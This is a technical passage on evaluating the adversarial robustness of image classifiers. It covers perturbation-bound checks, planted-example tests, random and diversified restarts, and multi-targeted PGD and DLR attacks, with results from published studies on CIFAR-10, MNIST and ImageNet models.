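The only change to the attack on the ensemble was an increase from 10 to 100 steps. Robust accuracy fell to 0% more easily than in Tramèr and colleagues' tests, probably because the perturbation bound was about three times as large.

Most of the other attacks needed a repair other than more iterations. On the distilled network, a longer attack with the same zero gradients would have found no adversarial examples, but using the logits directly lowered accuracy to 1%. The JPEG defense had seemed robust because its evaluators attacked a network without the compression. Deep neural rejection adds a class for suspicious inputs, and the original attack sometimes got stuck in that class, so the repaired attack avoids it.

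Neither version of APGD is reliable across the whole table, since cross-entropy fails badly on distillation and DLR fails on the detector. The DLR loss also works poorly on deep neural rejection, because the model gives nearly equal scores to all classes, which makes the loss's denominator extremely small. Even the repaired attack isn't always the strongest. It still triggered two indicators on k-winners-take-all, so the true robust accuracy there may be below 9%.

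Pintor and colleagues mostly chose defenses whose evaluations were already known to be wrong, so their results show that the indicators can detect bad attacks but provide less evidence about false alarms. For comparison, they also tried two sound evaluations, one of an undefended network and one of an adversarially trained model, and neither triggered an indicator.

### Changing the perturbation bound

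The loss curve can look normal even when the attack is searching the wrong region. Evaluators can also check the attack by changing the perturbation bound to a value for which they know the expected result.

A larger bound ε allows every change that a smaller one does, so robust accuracy should fall or stay the same as ε grows. In *Smooth Adversarial Training*, accuracy falls by more than 25% when ε goes from 4 to 8 (in units of 1/255), and reaches zero at 16.

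Plotting accuracy against ε can expose a run that is too short. If an attack starts from the original image and takes ten steps of 0.003, it can't change any pixel by more than 0.03. The curve is then flat from ε = 0.03 to ε = 0.1, because the attack can't reach the larger changes that the higher limit allows.

With a large enough bound, the attack should always succeed, because the allowed set includes images of other classes. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* says accuracy should fall to the level of random guessing or lower at high distortion. The distortion needed depends on the dataset. People can often still read a handwritten digit after l-infinity noise of 0.3, while noise of 0.2 makes most CIFAR-10 images unrecognizable.

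Tramèr and colleagues used this check on the error-correcting-code defense. Its developers had shown that accuracy fell as ε grew and took this as evidence against gradient masking. But accuracy didn't reach 0% at ε = 0.5, where an attacker can turn every image into the same gray square. The implementation passed the outputs through a sigmoid, a logarithm, a softmax and another logarithm, which made the gradient numerically unstable. By removing the unnecessary operations and switching to a margin loss, Tramèr and colleagues lowered accuracy at ε = 0.031 from the reported 57% to less than 20%, and the further changes described above brought it below 5%.

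The same reasoning applies outside images. Another defense that Tramèr and colleagues studied detects adversarial audio by comparing the transcription of a whole recording with that of its first part. Its developers' attack sometimes failed even with no limit on the added noise, when the noise could have drowned out the recording. Tramèr and colleagues built a similar attack that succeeded every time.

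An attack's failure without a perturbation bound doesn't always mean that its bounded result is badly wrong. Pintor and colleagues ran APGD on six more defenses that had reported high robustness, and all six triggered the unconstrained-attack indicator. They concluded that all these evaluations were unreliable. That seems too strong, because an unbounded search may get stuck in regions that the bounded attack never enters.

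The share of images on which the unbounded attack fails also does not reliably indicate the size of the error. This share was lowest for the MMA-trained model when the attack used cross-entropy, at two images in ten. Yet results from Yu, Xu and colleagues suggest that a cross-entropy attack overstates this model's robust accuracy by about eight points.

### Planting adversarial examples

The evaluator cannot tell from any of these checks whether an adversarial example exists within the actual perturbation bound. Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, solve this problem by changing the model so that one certainly exists, and a competent attack should then find it.

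Their binarization test builds a small two-class problem around each test image:

1. Draw random points well inside the allowed set and others on its boundary.
2. Run all the points through the original network, except for its last layer.
3. Train a new last layer to put the original image and the inner points in one class and the boundary points in the other.
4. Run the original attack on the new model, starting from the original image.

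If the new layer separates the two groups perfectly, every boundary point is an adversarial example; otherwise, the evaluator skips the image. The new layer's logits have roughly the same range as the original ones, so that the attack faces the same numerical difficulties. The score is the share of images on which the attack succeeds, and a score of at least 0.95 is a pass.

The test must be hard enough to distinguish an effective attack from random guessing. Zimmermann and colleagues therefore compare the attack with random guessing, using about as many random points as the attack tries. They recommend starting with the hardest version of the test and making it easier until the attack succeeds almost every time. If random guessing then succeeds nearly as often, passing the test doesn't show that the attack is effective.

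They applied the test to published evaluations of 13 defenses, and 11 failed. Earlier attacks had already broken all but two of these defenses.

One of the two was by Sarkar and colleagues, who had reported 60.15% robust accuracy. Their attack scored 0.04, so it missed the planted example on 96% of images. The code let the network's normalization statistics change during the attack, which altered the model being attacked. Zimmermann and colleagues froze the statistics and increased the number of PGD steps from 20 to 75. The score rose to 1.0, and the defense's robust accuracy fell to 1% or less.

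The other defense was a detector by Yang and colleagues. For detectors, the test has a second version in which the attack must find an example the detector catches, so an attack that ignores the detector can't pass both. The original attack scored 0.26 and 0.63 on the two versions. A new attack that targeted both the classifier and the detector scored 0.99 and lowered robust accuracy from 99% to below 12%.

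Two flawed evaluations passed the binarization test. One, by Sen and colleagues, attacked the class that the model predicted instead of the true class, so if the model was already wrong, the attack could correct its mistake. The test can't catch this because its new two-class model is always right before the attack. For the other evaluation, the test was too easy because random guessing found the planted examples more than 75% of the time.

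An attack can also fail the test even if it can break the real defense. For four of the defenses, the later attack that broke the defense scored below 0.95. A low score is a reason to improve the attack, but it doesn't measure how much lower the real robust accuracy is.

The test can miss some important failures because it uses only two classes. A planted model has just one wrong class, so the attack can't choose a bad target. Cross-entropy also works better with two classes, because a high enough loss then always means an error. An attack could still pass the test even if it spreads its effort over nine wrong classes on the original CIFAR-10 model.

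Passing every check therefore shows that the code works and that the attack can find some adversarial examples in a similar model. It doesn't prove that the attack found the ones that exist in the original model, where another starting point, target or loss might still succeed. Pintor and colleagues compare the checks to software tests, which can reveal known bugs but can't show that a program has none.

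### Shortened evaluations

Many researchers now use AutoAttack, partly to avoid choosing these settings themselves. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) cites AutoAttack's automatic convergence checks as one reason for its popularity. This slightly overstates what the checks do, since APGD doesn't extend the run when the iteration budget is too small.

Researchers also reduce computation by testing fewer images. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* uses 1,024 validation images for each model. If robust accuracy is near 50%, the standard error from sampling that many images is about 1.6 percentage points. That is small enough to distinguish a robust model from a weak one, but not to rank two similar models.

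In *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword*, Wang (2026) proposes a defense that adds a new final classifier, based on distances between features, to existing robust models. For CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, Wang evaluates it on a quarter of the test images, with 40 attack steps instead of 100. These two changes alone cut the number of gradient steps by about 90%. Wang also leaves out FAB, one of the attacks in AutoAttack, judging it too weak to matter for these models. The shorter runs and the omission of FAB follow an earlier evaluation by Bartoldson and colleagues.

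Wang defends the shorter runs by arguing that the attack usually succeeds early on vulnerable images, and that more steps rarely break the rest. *Smooth Adversarial Training* reports results that suggest this is reasonable for ordinary adversarially trained models. Wang estimates that the reported accuracies are about 0.5 points higher than those on the RobustBench leaderboard, but argues that the comparisons remain fair because the same attack is used on every model.

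But the same attack can have a different error on each model. The estimate of 0.5 points applies only to the original models, because the leaderboard has no scores for Wang's versions of them. Wang's new classifier depends on which class the original ranks first, and this can change abruptly during an attack. Wang acknowledges that this obfuscates the gradients, and so attacks two substitute models, tests the resulting adversarial examples on the new classifier, and also runs a gradient-free attack on it directly. Forty steps could easily be enough for the original model and too few for the new one.

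The claimed improvements range from 0.4 to 5.6 percentage points. The smallest, on CIFAR-100, is a net gain of 10 images out of 2,500. If the original and new models gave different results under attack on 125 of these images, chance alone would typically produce a difference of about 11 images in either direction. The largest improvement is far too big for sampling error to explain, but a weaker attack on the new model could account for part of it.

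An evaluator with little computing power can estimate how much a short attack overstates robust accuracy by running a longer attack on a small sample of the images the model still classifies correctly. Images that the short attack has already broken need no more work. Suppose a 40-step attack leaves 70% of 2,500 images correctly classified. Running 1,000 steps on 100 of those images takes about as many gradient steps as the original run. If the longer attack breaks two of the 100, the short attack overstated robust accuracy by roughly 1.4 percentage points. The evaluator should do this for both the original model and the new one, because the error in the comparison is the difference between the two overstatements.

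## Random restarts and starting points

An attack can converge from one starting point and miss an adversarial example that it would have found from another. This happens because a neural network's loss can have many local maxima, and the starting point determines which one the attack reaches. If the loss were concave, every uphill path would lead to the same highest value, and a well-tuned attack would reach it from anywhere in the allowed set.

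The three-class example used earlier for the margin loss shows this in one dimension. The input x can move between −1 and 1, and the model misclassifies x only below about −0.78, where class C overtakes the true class. An attack with small steps moves left if it starts below −0.15, where C is the runner-up. Otherwise it moves right and fails. The attack always fails from the original input at 0, but succeeds with probability 0.42 from a uniformly random start.

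### How restarts add up

If each start succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then the chance that at least one of R restarts succeeds (counting the first run as a restart) is

```
1 - (1 - p)^R
```

In the example above, an attack with two restarts succeeds 67% of the time, and an attack with ten almost always succeeds. To reach a 95% chance of success, an attack needs 5 restarts if each has a 50% chance of succeeding, and about 300 if each has a 1% chance.

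The value of p varies between images in a test set. Suppose every image has an adversarial example, and p is 0.5 for half of them and 0.01 for the other half, which gives an average of 0.255. The table compares this mixed set with one in which every image has a p of 0.255.

| Restarts | Broken, mixed population | Broken, p = 0.255 for all |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25.5% | 25.5% |
| 10 | 54.7% | 94.7% |
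| 20 | 59.1% | 99.7% |
| 100 | 81.7% | 100% |

The average is misleading because the easy images break in the first few restarts, leaving only the hard ones for later restarts. An eleventh restart breaks only about 0.5% of the images. An evaluator who sees the curve flatten might stop and report a robust accuracy of 45%, although the true value is zero.

Counting how many restarts succeeded on each image helps show whether the attack has missed images it could break. In the mixed population, about 5% of images break on exactly one restart out of ten, compared with 1% if p were 0.5 for every image. When many images break only once, others with a similar p have probably survived every restart by chance. This check requires running all the restarts even after one has succeeded, and it can't detect images with a p so low that no restart broke any of them.

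The formula also assumes that the model is deterministic. On a randomized classifier, restarts can lower accuracy by chance alone, so *Boosting Adversarial Robustness using Feature Level Stochastic Smoothing* (2023) fixes the model's random noise during each attack. With the noise fixed, extra restarts hardly changed robust accuracy, which the paper takes as a sign that there is no gradient masking. This is weak evidence, because accuracy also changes little when each restart has only a small chance of breaking the remaining images.

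### Clean logit pairing and logit squeezing

Kannan and colleagues proposed two variants of adversarial logit pairing that take less compute because they need no adversarial examples during training. Clean logit pairing penalizes differences between the logits of randomly paired training images, and logit squeezing penalizes large logits. Both methods add random noise to the training images.

In *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks*, Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2018) trained their own logit pairing models because Kannan and colleagues hadn't released any. They plotted the cross-entropy loss around individual images along two random directions. With clean logit pairing on MNIST, the loss surface had many local maxima where a gradient attack could get stuck.

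They then tried a grid of step sizes and step counts on 1,000 test images. On MNIST, with ε = 0.3, attacks with more and larger steps succeeded more often than the default of 40 steps of size 0.01. Finally, they ran the attack with 200 steps of about 0.2 from 10,000 random starts. The table shows robust accuracy on MNIST.

| Training method | 40 steps of 0.01, 1 start | 200 steps of 0.2, 1 start | 200 steps of 0.2, 10,000 starts |
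|---|---|---|---|
| Clean logit pairing | 62.4% | 29.1% | 4.1% |
| Logit squeezing | 70.6% | 39.0% | 5.0% |
| Adversarial training | 95.2% | 92.7% | 88.0% |
| Adversarial training with adversarial logit pairing | 96.6% | 93.8% | 85.7% |

For logit squeezing, changing the step size and step count together lowered accuracy by 31.6 points, and the restarts lowered it by another 34. For clean logit pairing, the two reductions were 33.3 and 25 points. The table can't separate the effects of step size and step count. It also doesn't include many restarts with the default steps, which might have lowered accuracy by more or less than they did after tuning.

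A single tuned run broke about 60% of the images that the logit-squeezing model had classified correctly. If each run had a 60% chance of breaking any given image, ten restarts would have broken practically all of them, but 5% survived 10,000 restarts. For each surviving image, either no adversarial example exists or a single run very probably has less than a 0.03% chance of finding one.

For the model with clean logit pairing, Mosbach and colleagues also plotted the final loss from each of the 10,000 starts on individual images. On some images, only a small share of starts reached a loss above 2.30, which guarantees an error when there are ten classes. With a single start, these images would usually have counted as robust.

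Restarts contributed less on the other datasets, where the attack used only 100 restarts. On CIFAR-10, with ε = 16/255, changing the steps reduced the logit-squeezing model's accuracy from 27.0% to 7.0%, and adding restarts reduced it to 1.7%. For a model that Kannan and colleagues had released for Tiny ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet, accuracy fell from 31.8% to 10.0% and then to 3.6% with the same two changes. In both cases, restarts account for less than a quarter of the total reduction.

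The restarts also reversed a comparison between defenses. With one start, adding adversarial logit pairing to adversarial training on MNIST seemed to improve robustness by about one point. With 10,000 starts, the combination was 2.3 points worse than adversarial training alone.

### When all the maxima are similar

Mądry and colleagues had found much less variation between starts. They ran PGD from 100,000 random points around each of five images from MNIST and five from CIFAR-10, on ordinary and adversarially trained networks. The runs ended at many local maxima, about as far apart as random points in the allowed set. But for each image and network, the final losses were close together, with no outliers. Mądry and colleagues conjectured that no attack using only gradients would find much better maxima than PGD.

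Both sets of results can be right because they concern different models. Clean logit pairing made the loss surface rugged, whereas adversarial training explicitly lowers the loss that PGD can reach and may leave fewer isolated peaks. Still, five images per dataset are too few to rule out a small group of images for which a few rare starting points work much better than the rest. Mosbach and colleagues' adversarially trained MNIST model lost 4.7 points of accuracy when the attack used restarts, which is hard to explain if the starting point never matters.

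Similar losses can also lead to different outcomes. If all the maxima for an image lie close to the decision boundary, a small difference in loss can decide whether the model misclassifies it.

### The original image and random noise

Croce and Hein describe two standard starting points for PGD: the original image, and the original image plus random noise. Without noise, plain PGD takes the same path every time, so restarting it doesn't help. Mosbach and colleagues also found that one model trained with adversarial logit pairing had a local maximum of the loss at the original image, so small gradient steps from there can't make progress.

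For an l-infinity attack, uniform noise changes each pixel value by a random amount between −ε and ε. This moves the image far in pixel space but may barely affect the logits. Suppose a logit is a weighted sum of CIFAR-10's 3,072 pixel values, with every weight of magnitude m. The most damaging change shifts the logit by 3,072εm. With random noise, the increases and decreases mostly cancel, so the typical shift is √(3,072/3) · εm = 32εm, about 1% of the maximum. On a nearly linear model, different noisy starts therefore give almost the same logits.

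An attack can also use its earlier results to choose how far from the original input to restart. FAB, which looks for the smallest change that causes an error, restarts from random points at half the distance of the closest adversarial example found so far (*Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack*, 2019).

### Output-diversified initialization

Tashiro, Song and Ermon (2020), in *Diversity Can Be Transferred*, choose starts that differ in the model's outputs. For each restart, their method draws a random weight between −1 and 1 for every class and takes two gradient steps to raise the weighted sum of the logits:

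```
w    = one random weight per class, each between -1 and 1
x[0] = random point in the allowed set
for k = 0, 1:
    x[k+1] = project( x[k] + ε · sign( ∇(w · z(x[k])) ) )
```

Here z(x) is the list of logits. An ordinary attack then starts from x[2].

In an example with three classes, where the true class comes first, weights of (−0.9, 0.1, 0.7) make the two steps lower the true class's logit and mainly raise the third class's. Weights of (0.8, −0.5, 0.2) would instead raise the true class's logit and give a worse start than the original image. A single diversified start can therefore do worse than a noisy one, and the benefit comes from trying several directions.

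Tashiro and colleagues measured the diversity of starting points by generating ten for each of 100 CIFAR-10 images and calculating the average distance between their logits. The distance was 0.38 for uniform noise and 6.41 for diversified starts. Two steps of ordinary PGD from noise gave only 0.43, so the diversity came from the random directions and not just from the use of gradients.

They then compared noise starts with diversified starts, using 20 restarts each. In the diversified attack, the two diversification steps replaced the first two PGD steps, so both attacks used the same amount of computation. Switching from noise to diversified starts lowered robust accuracy from 46.06% to 44.45% on Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 model, from 43.5% to 42.3% on an adversarially trained ImageNet model, and only from 90.31% to 90.21% on an MNIST model.

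Tashiro and colleagues suggest that the gain was small on MNIST because that network has fewer nonlinear operations. But Gowal and colleagues found that the MNIST model is less linear than the CIFAR-10 models near an image, where the attack takes place. Random noise may already be enough to reach different maxima on a rugged loss surface, while a nearly linear model may need starting points deliberately moved towards different classes.

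The next table shows results on six CIFAR-10 defenses at ε = 8/255, with the usual 20 steps per run.

| Defense | 1 noise start | 20 noise starts | 20 diversified starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsupervised adversarial training | 62.63% | 61.93% | 57.43% |
| Training with extra unlabelled images | 61.17% | 60.77% | 59.93% |
| Feature scattering | 59.69% | 56.49% | 39.52% |
| Metric learning | 50.57% | 49.91% | 47.64% |
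| "Free" adversarial training | 47.19% | 46.39% | 44.20% |
| You Only Propagate Once | 47.70% | 47.07% | 45.09% |

Twenty noisy starts lowered accuracy by less than one point on five of the six models. Diversified starts lowered it by another 0.8 to 17 points and changed the ranking, moving feature scattering from third place to last. The probability p in the restart formula therefore depends on both the image and the method of choosing starts, so a flat curve for noisy starts is little evidence of how other starts would perform.

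With ten diversification steps and a tuned schedule for the remaining 140 steps, the same method lowered the accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 model to 44.00%. The best earlier attack, by Gowal and colleagues, aims at a new class on each restart and had reached 44.03%, a difference of three images out of 10,000. But the diversified attack took only 20 runs of 150 steps, or 3,000 gradient steps per image, compared with the 180,000 that Tashiro and colleagues give for the earlier attack. They describe this as 50 times less computation, though the ratio of their figures is 60.

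On MNIST, the attack with better starts still needed 1,000 runs of 1,000 steps to lower accuracy to 88.13%, slightly below the previous best of 88.21%.

### More steps or more restarts

With a fixed compute budget, each additional restart makes every run shorter. The table compares three ways to divide 1,000 gradient steps for two hypothetical images. For each image, p is the chance that one run succeeds.

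| Division | p, image A | Total chance, A | p, image B | Total chance, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 runs of 20 steps | 0.02 | 64% | 0 | 0% |
| 10 runs of 100 steps | 0.05 | 40% | 0.3 | 97% |
| 1 run of 1,000 steps | 0.06 | 6% | 0.6 | 60% |

The attack succeeds on image A only from some starting points, and running it longer adds little once it has moved in the wrong direction. On image B, it needs more than 20 steps from any start. No single split of the budget between steps and restarts is best for both images, and an evaluator doesn't know p in advance. Gowal and colleagues call the trade-off unclear and recommend tuning the attack with one restart, then adding as many restarts as the budget allows.

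When an attack hasn't converged, it needs more steps before it needs more restarts. On Pang and colleagues' ensemble, for example, extra steps lowered robust accuracy much more than restarts did.

Once the runs are long enough, the value of restarts depends on the model. Croce and Hein ran APGD on the cross-entropy loss once and with five restarts, using 100 steps per run. The five restarts lowered robust accuracy by 0.2 points on the Mądry and TRADES models for CIFAR-10, but by 1.2 points on the Mądry model for MNIST and 0.5 points on the TRADES one. Gowal and colleagues concluded that restarts mattered much more than the loss on the Mądry MNIST model, while on CIFAR-10 extra restarts of ordinary PGD stopped helping.

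Using a very large number of restarts can be an inefficient way to make up for a weak attack. On the CIFAR-10 Mądry model, tuned PGD lowered accuracy to 45.18% with ten runs of 20 steps and to 44.51% with 180 runs of 1,000 steps, a further drop of 0.67 points for 900 times the computation. The diversified attack lowered accuracy to 44.45% with 400 steps per image.

*Using Pre-Training Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty* (2019) reports a result more favourable to restarts. On its CIFAR-10 model, an attack with 100 steps and no restarts changed accuracy only from 57.4% to 57.2%. Marius Mosbach then reduced it to 52.9% with 100 steps and 1,000 restarts. He used 1,000 test images, so the standard error is about 1.6 points. Accuracy under AutoAttack was later measured at 54.92% on the full test set, which suggests the sample may have been somewhat easier to attack than average.

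Some attacks explore within a single run, as APGD does by taking large steps early on. Chiang and colleagues proposed random step sizes partly as a less compute-intensive substitute for restarts.

In 2025, Doldo and colleagues tested a simple way to divide a fixed number of steps among random starts. Their attack moves to a new random start whenever fixed-step PGD enters a cycle. They gave each image 500 steps and compared the results with stopping at the first cycle. On four of their seven CIFAR models, runs on the surviving images cycled after about 40 steps on average, which left room for roughly a dozen starts. The extra starts lowered robust accuracy by 0.25 to 0.34 points and took 11 to 14 times as many steps on those images. On the other three models, the change was 0.1 points or less.

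Restarting an attack is clearly better than letting it continue around a cycle. But if each noisy start has a 1% chance of breaking an image, a dozen starts would break it only about 11% of the time, so the small gains from restarting don't show that the remaining images are robust.

Two other papers checked whether restarts affect comparisons between models. *Understanding Sensitivity of Differential Attention through the Lens of Adversarial Robustness* (2025) attacked vision transformers and CLIP models, which match images with text, from three random starts per input. The extra starts raised the attack success rate, but models with differential attention, a modified attention mechanism, remained at least as vulnerable as standard ones. *Margin-Drop Coordinates for Cross-Budget Robustness Evaluation* (2026) used ten-step PGD to rank 20 encoder networks. The rankings with one restart and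 five restarts were almost identical, with a rank correlation above 0.97.

These checks support using few restarts to roughly compare similar models under the same attack. They can't rule out the kind of reversal that Mosbach and colleagues found with 10,000 starts, because five restarts have only a 5% chance of breaking an image that each restart breaks with probability 0.01. An evaluator can look for such images with less compute by restarting only on images that survived the first run and by using diversified starts for some attempts.

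## Targeted, untargeted and multi-targeted attacks

An untargeted attack tries to make the model predict any wrong class, while a targeted attack aims for a specific wrong class chosen in advance. If an attack fails on an image, the evaluator can restart it from another point or try a targeted attack.

Researchers use targets for two purposes. In some evaluations, the target is the attacker's goal. A malware author, for example, needs a classifier to label a malicious file harmless, and gains nothing if it mistakes the file for another kind of malware. In others, including those that measure robust accuracy, any error counts and the target only guides the search. An attack that aims for "truck" then succeeds even if the model wrongly answers "ship", though it would fail if the attacker needed "truck".

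### Defenses tested on one target per image

Making a model predict a chosen wrong class is at least as hard as causing any error, since every targeted success is also an error. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* therefore treats targeted success as the more meaningful result for an attack, but says that defenders will find it harder to show robustness to untargeted attacks than to targeted ones.

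A defense tested on only one target class per image can look far stronger than it is. Suppose an attacker can reach exactly one wrong class for every image, so the true robust accuracy is zero. With ten classes, a perfect attack that picks its target at random chooses the reachable class one time in nine, so the model appears to withstand 89% of attacks. With a thousand classes, it appears to withstand 99.9%.

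*Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* defines three ways to choose the target. In the average case, the attacker picks a wrong class at random. In the best case, the attacker tries every wrong class and reports the result for the easiest one, and in the worst case, for the hardest. On ImageNet, Carlini and Wagner approximated the last two by trying 100 random classes. Some evaluators instead target the least-likely class, which the model gives the lowest probability on the original image. This class tends to be a hard target, and attacking it takes only one run. Only the best case matches robust accuracy, because a model is robust on an image only if the attack fails for every wrong class.

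Whether an attack is targeted can change measured accuracy by 20 percentage points. *Stable and Efficient Adversarial Training through Local Linearization* (2022) reports that one CIFAR-10 model's accuracy under 20 steps of PGD was 73.05% with least-likely targets, 70.11% with random targets and 53.02% with no target.

The difference was larger still on a well-known ImageNet defense. In *Feature Denoising for Improving Adversarial Robustness*, Xie, Wu and colleagues (2018) added layers that smooth a network's internal features, and trained it on attacks with random targets. They also tested it with random targets, at ε = 16/255. After 2,000 steps of PGD, the network still classified 42.6% of images correctly. The last thousand steps had made little difference, so the attack had largely converged, but only towards one arbitrary class per image. When Qin, Martens and colleagues (2019) ran an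 untargeted attack on the same network in *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization*, using 1,000 images, its accuracy fell to 7.5%.

Random targets also affected the comparison between models. In Xie and colleagues' test, the network with denoising layers was 3.4 points more accurate than the same network without them. Gowal and colleagues later attacked both networks using many target classes and found them about equally robust.

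A random-target score doesn't measure robustness to untargeted attacks, though there is a case for random targets on ImageNet, which has many similar classes, such as breeds of dog. Confusing two breeds may do little harm. Qin and colleagues also suspect that a bound of 16/255 is too large, because the altered images seem to contain parts of objects from other classes. These are reasons to change the classes or the bound.

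### A new target at each restart

To find the best case, an attack needs at least one run for each wrong class. Gowal and colleagues' multi-targeted attack does this with ordinary PGD:

```
for each wrong class t:
    repeat N times:
        x[0] = random point in the allowed set
        run PGD on x to maximize z_t - z_y
        stop if the model makes any error
```

Unlike the rival in the margin loss, t stays fixed for the whole run.

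Gowal and colleagues illustrate the advantage with a linear classifier that has three classes and a single number as its input. The true class is 0, and the attacker may change the input by δ. The following numbers behave like their example, with δ between −1 and 1:

```
z_1 - z_0 = -0.5 + 0.3δ
z_2 - z_0 = -0.5 - 0.8δ
```

The model never predicts class 1, because that class's difference reaches only −0.2, at the right-hand end. It predicts class 2 at the left-hand end, where that class's difference is 0.3. As in the earlier three-class example, the result of an attack on the margin loss depends on where it starts. An attack that starts in the right half climbs to δ = 1 and fails, while one that starts in the left half climbs to δ = −1 and succeeds. With two random restarts, the chance of success is 1 − 0.5² = 75%.

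The multi-targeted attack also makes two runs. The first targets class 1 and fails. The second maximizes z_2 − z_0, which rises steadily to the left, so it reaches the error from any start and the attack always succeeds. Gowal and colleagues also give a harder version in which two restarts on the margin loss succeed only 25% of the time, while the two targeted runs together still always succeed.

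### The guarantee for linear models

The same reasoning holds for any number of inputs and classes. Suppose the logits are linear functions of the input throughout the allowed set, and this set is convex, meaning that it contains the straight line between any two of its points. The usual l-infinity and l2 sets are convex. Gowal and colleagues prove that the multi-targeted attack then finds the strongest possible attack with one run per wrong class.

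The proof depends on exchanging two maxima:

```
max over x of [ max over t of (z_t - z_y) ]
  = max over t of [ max over x of (z_t - z_y) ]
```

An attack on the margin loss tries to compute the left side. For a linear model, the expression in brackets is the maximum of several linear functions. It can have local maxima at several corners of the allowed set, and the starting point determines which one the attack reaches. On the right side, each inner problem maximizes a single linear function over a convex set, so every local maximum is global and gradient ascent can reach one from any starting point. The attack then takes the best result over the classes. Switching the loss to cross-entropy doesn't avoid the problem on the left side, because for a linear model cross-entropy can also have several local maxima.

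Gowal and colleagues tested how often this matters on a million random linear classifiers with one input and three classes. They counted only cases in which some allowed change caused an error. Ordinary PGD with two restarts found the error in 96.16% of these cases, and the multi-targeted attack found it in all of them.

Ordinary PGD never failed when both wrong classes were reachable. When only one was reachable, its success rate fell to 92.39%, because the attack could move toward the unreachable class instead. A robust model is likely to have few reachable wrong classes, so ordinary PGD is least reliable on the models where accurate measurement matters most.

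The guarantee doesn't extend to deep networks, where z_t − z_y is a curved function of the image and a run towards the right target class can still stop at a local maximum. Gowal and colleagues construct cases in which the margin loss succeeds from more starting points than the fixed targets do. They expect fixed targets to work well when a network is nearly linear around an image. To test for near-linearity, they compared the gradients of the logits at 100 random points around each of ten test images, since in a linear model these gradients would all be the same. The gradients were nearly the same in their adversarially trained CIFAR-10 models, but not in the Mądry MNIST model.

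### Results on the Mądry and TRADES models

The results follow the same pattern. The first two attacks in the table each used 180,000 gradient steps per image on CIFAR-10 and 1.8 million on MNIST. The third adds runs on the margin loss to the multi-targeted attack and uses about 11% more steps.

| Model | Tuned PGD | Multi-targeted | Multi-targeted and margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry, CIFAR-10 | 44.51% | 44.05% | 44.03% |
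| TRADES, CIFAR-10 | 53.70% | 53.07% | 53.07% |
| Mądry, MNIST | 88.21% | 88.43% | 88.36% |

On CIFAR-10, attacks with fixed targets succeeded on 46 more images out of 10,000 against the Mądry model and 63 more against TRADES. On MNIST, where restarts matter more than the loss function, tuned PGD was the strongest of the three attacks.

These gains are small partly because the baseline was heavily tuned. Qin and colleagues found larger gains, which also changed the ranking of four training methods. All four models in the next table have the same architecture, and the attacks used ε = 8/255 on CIFAR-10.

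| Training method | Untargeted | Multi-targeted |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 55.26% | 49.79% |
| Local linearization | 54.95% | 52.81% |
| TRADES | 51.65% | 50.53% |
| Curvature regularization | 47.69% | 45.51% |

Adversarial training fell from first place to third. Local linearization, Qin and colleagues' own method, penalizes a network when its loss is nonlinear around a training image. They suggest that this makes weak attacks nearly as effective as strong ones, and that standard adversarial training may partly obfuscate its gradients. Linear logits wouldn't be enough to make weak attacks this effective, because the margin loss can fail even on a perfectly linear classifier, as the three-class example shows.

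### The targeted DLR loss

Croce and Hein adapted their scale-free loss to a chosen class t:

```
targeted DLR = (z_t - z_y) / ( z_(1) - (z_(3) + z_(4)) / 2 )
```

The denominator differs from that of the untargeted loss because the target class may have the third-highest logit. If the logits are (10, 8, 4, 2), with the true class first and the third class as the target, dividing by z_(1) − z_(3) would give (4 − 10)/(10 − 4) = −1, a constant with no gradient. Replacing z_(3) with the average of the third and fourth logits gives a loss of −6/7, and this loss varies with the image.

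Each APGD run took 100 steps. The untargeted attack used five restarts, and the targeted attack ran once towards each of the nine wrong classes with the highest logits.

| Model | Untargeted DLR | Targeted DLR |
|---|---|---|
| Mądry, CIFAR-10 | 46.03% | 44.28% |
| TRADES, CIFAR-10 | 54.04% | 53.10% |
| MMA training, CIFAR-10 | 50.26% | 41.74% |
| Feature scattering, CIFAR-10 | 48.96% | 37.29% |
| Sensible training, CIFAR-10 | 48.41% | 35.93% |
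| Adversarially trained network, ImageNet | 32.0% | 27.7% |
| Mądry, MNIST | 89.75% | 90.57% |

The targeted attack was stronger on 35 of 36 models for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. On MNIST it was weaker on six of nine models, although it took nearly twice as many steps. The extra steps may explain some of the smaller gains in the table, but they probably don't explain the drops of about 12 points on feature scattering and sensible training, two models with imbalanced gradients.

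Once the target is fixed, the DLR loss's rescaling may weaken the attack on ordinary models. In *Fast and Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with Minimum-Margin Attack*, Gao, Wang and colleagues (2022) compared seven ways of scaling the logits in 20-step PGD on one adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network. The plain difference z_t − z_y fooled the network on 5,219 of 10,000 images, and the targeted DLR loss on 5,078. Only two images fooled it under DLR alone. The likely cause is the gradient of the DLR denominator, which pulls the search away from the target. The test included no model with extreme logits, where the rescaling might help.

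### Shortlists for a thousand classes

A full multi-targeted attack needs one run for each wrong class, which means nine runs on CIFAR-10 and 999 on ImageNet. At 100 steps per run, the ImageNet attack would take 99,900 gradient steps per image. Qin and colleagues left this attack out of their ImageNet results because it could take several days even on 50 GPUs.

To save computation, multi-targeted attacks usually target only the classes with the highest logits on the original image. A short list gives most of the benefit of targeting every class. Gowal and colleagues found that targeting only the top two classes clearly beat ordinary PGD with equal computation on three of four CIFAR-10 models. Gao and colleagues compared lists of three and five classes with targeting every class.

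| Dataset | Success kept, top 3 | Time used, top 3 | Success kept, top 5 | Time used, top 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 99.13% | 33.58% | 99.78% | 55.72% |
| CIFAR-100 | 99.49% | 3.11% | 99.82% | 5.07% |
| SVHN | 98.78% | 33.33% | 99.67% | 55.49% |

The full search fooled the model on about half of the CIFAR-10 images, so keeping 99.13% of its successes raises the measured robust accuracy by a little under half a point. Gao and colleagues save more time by attacking the classes in order and stopping at the first error. With both savings, three targets take 76% less time than the full search on CIFAR-10 and 98.5% less on CIFAR-100.

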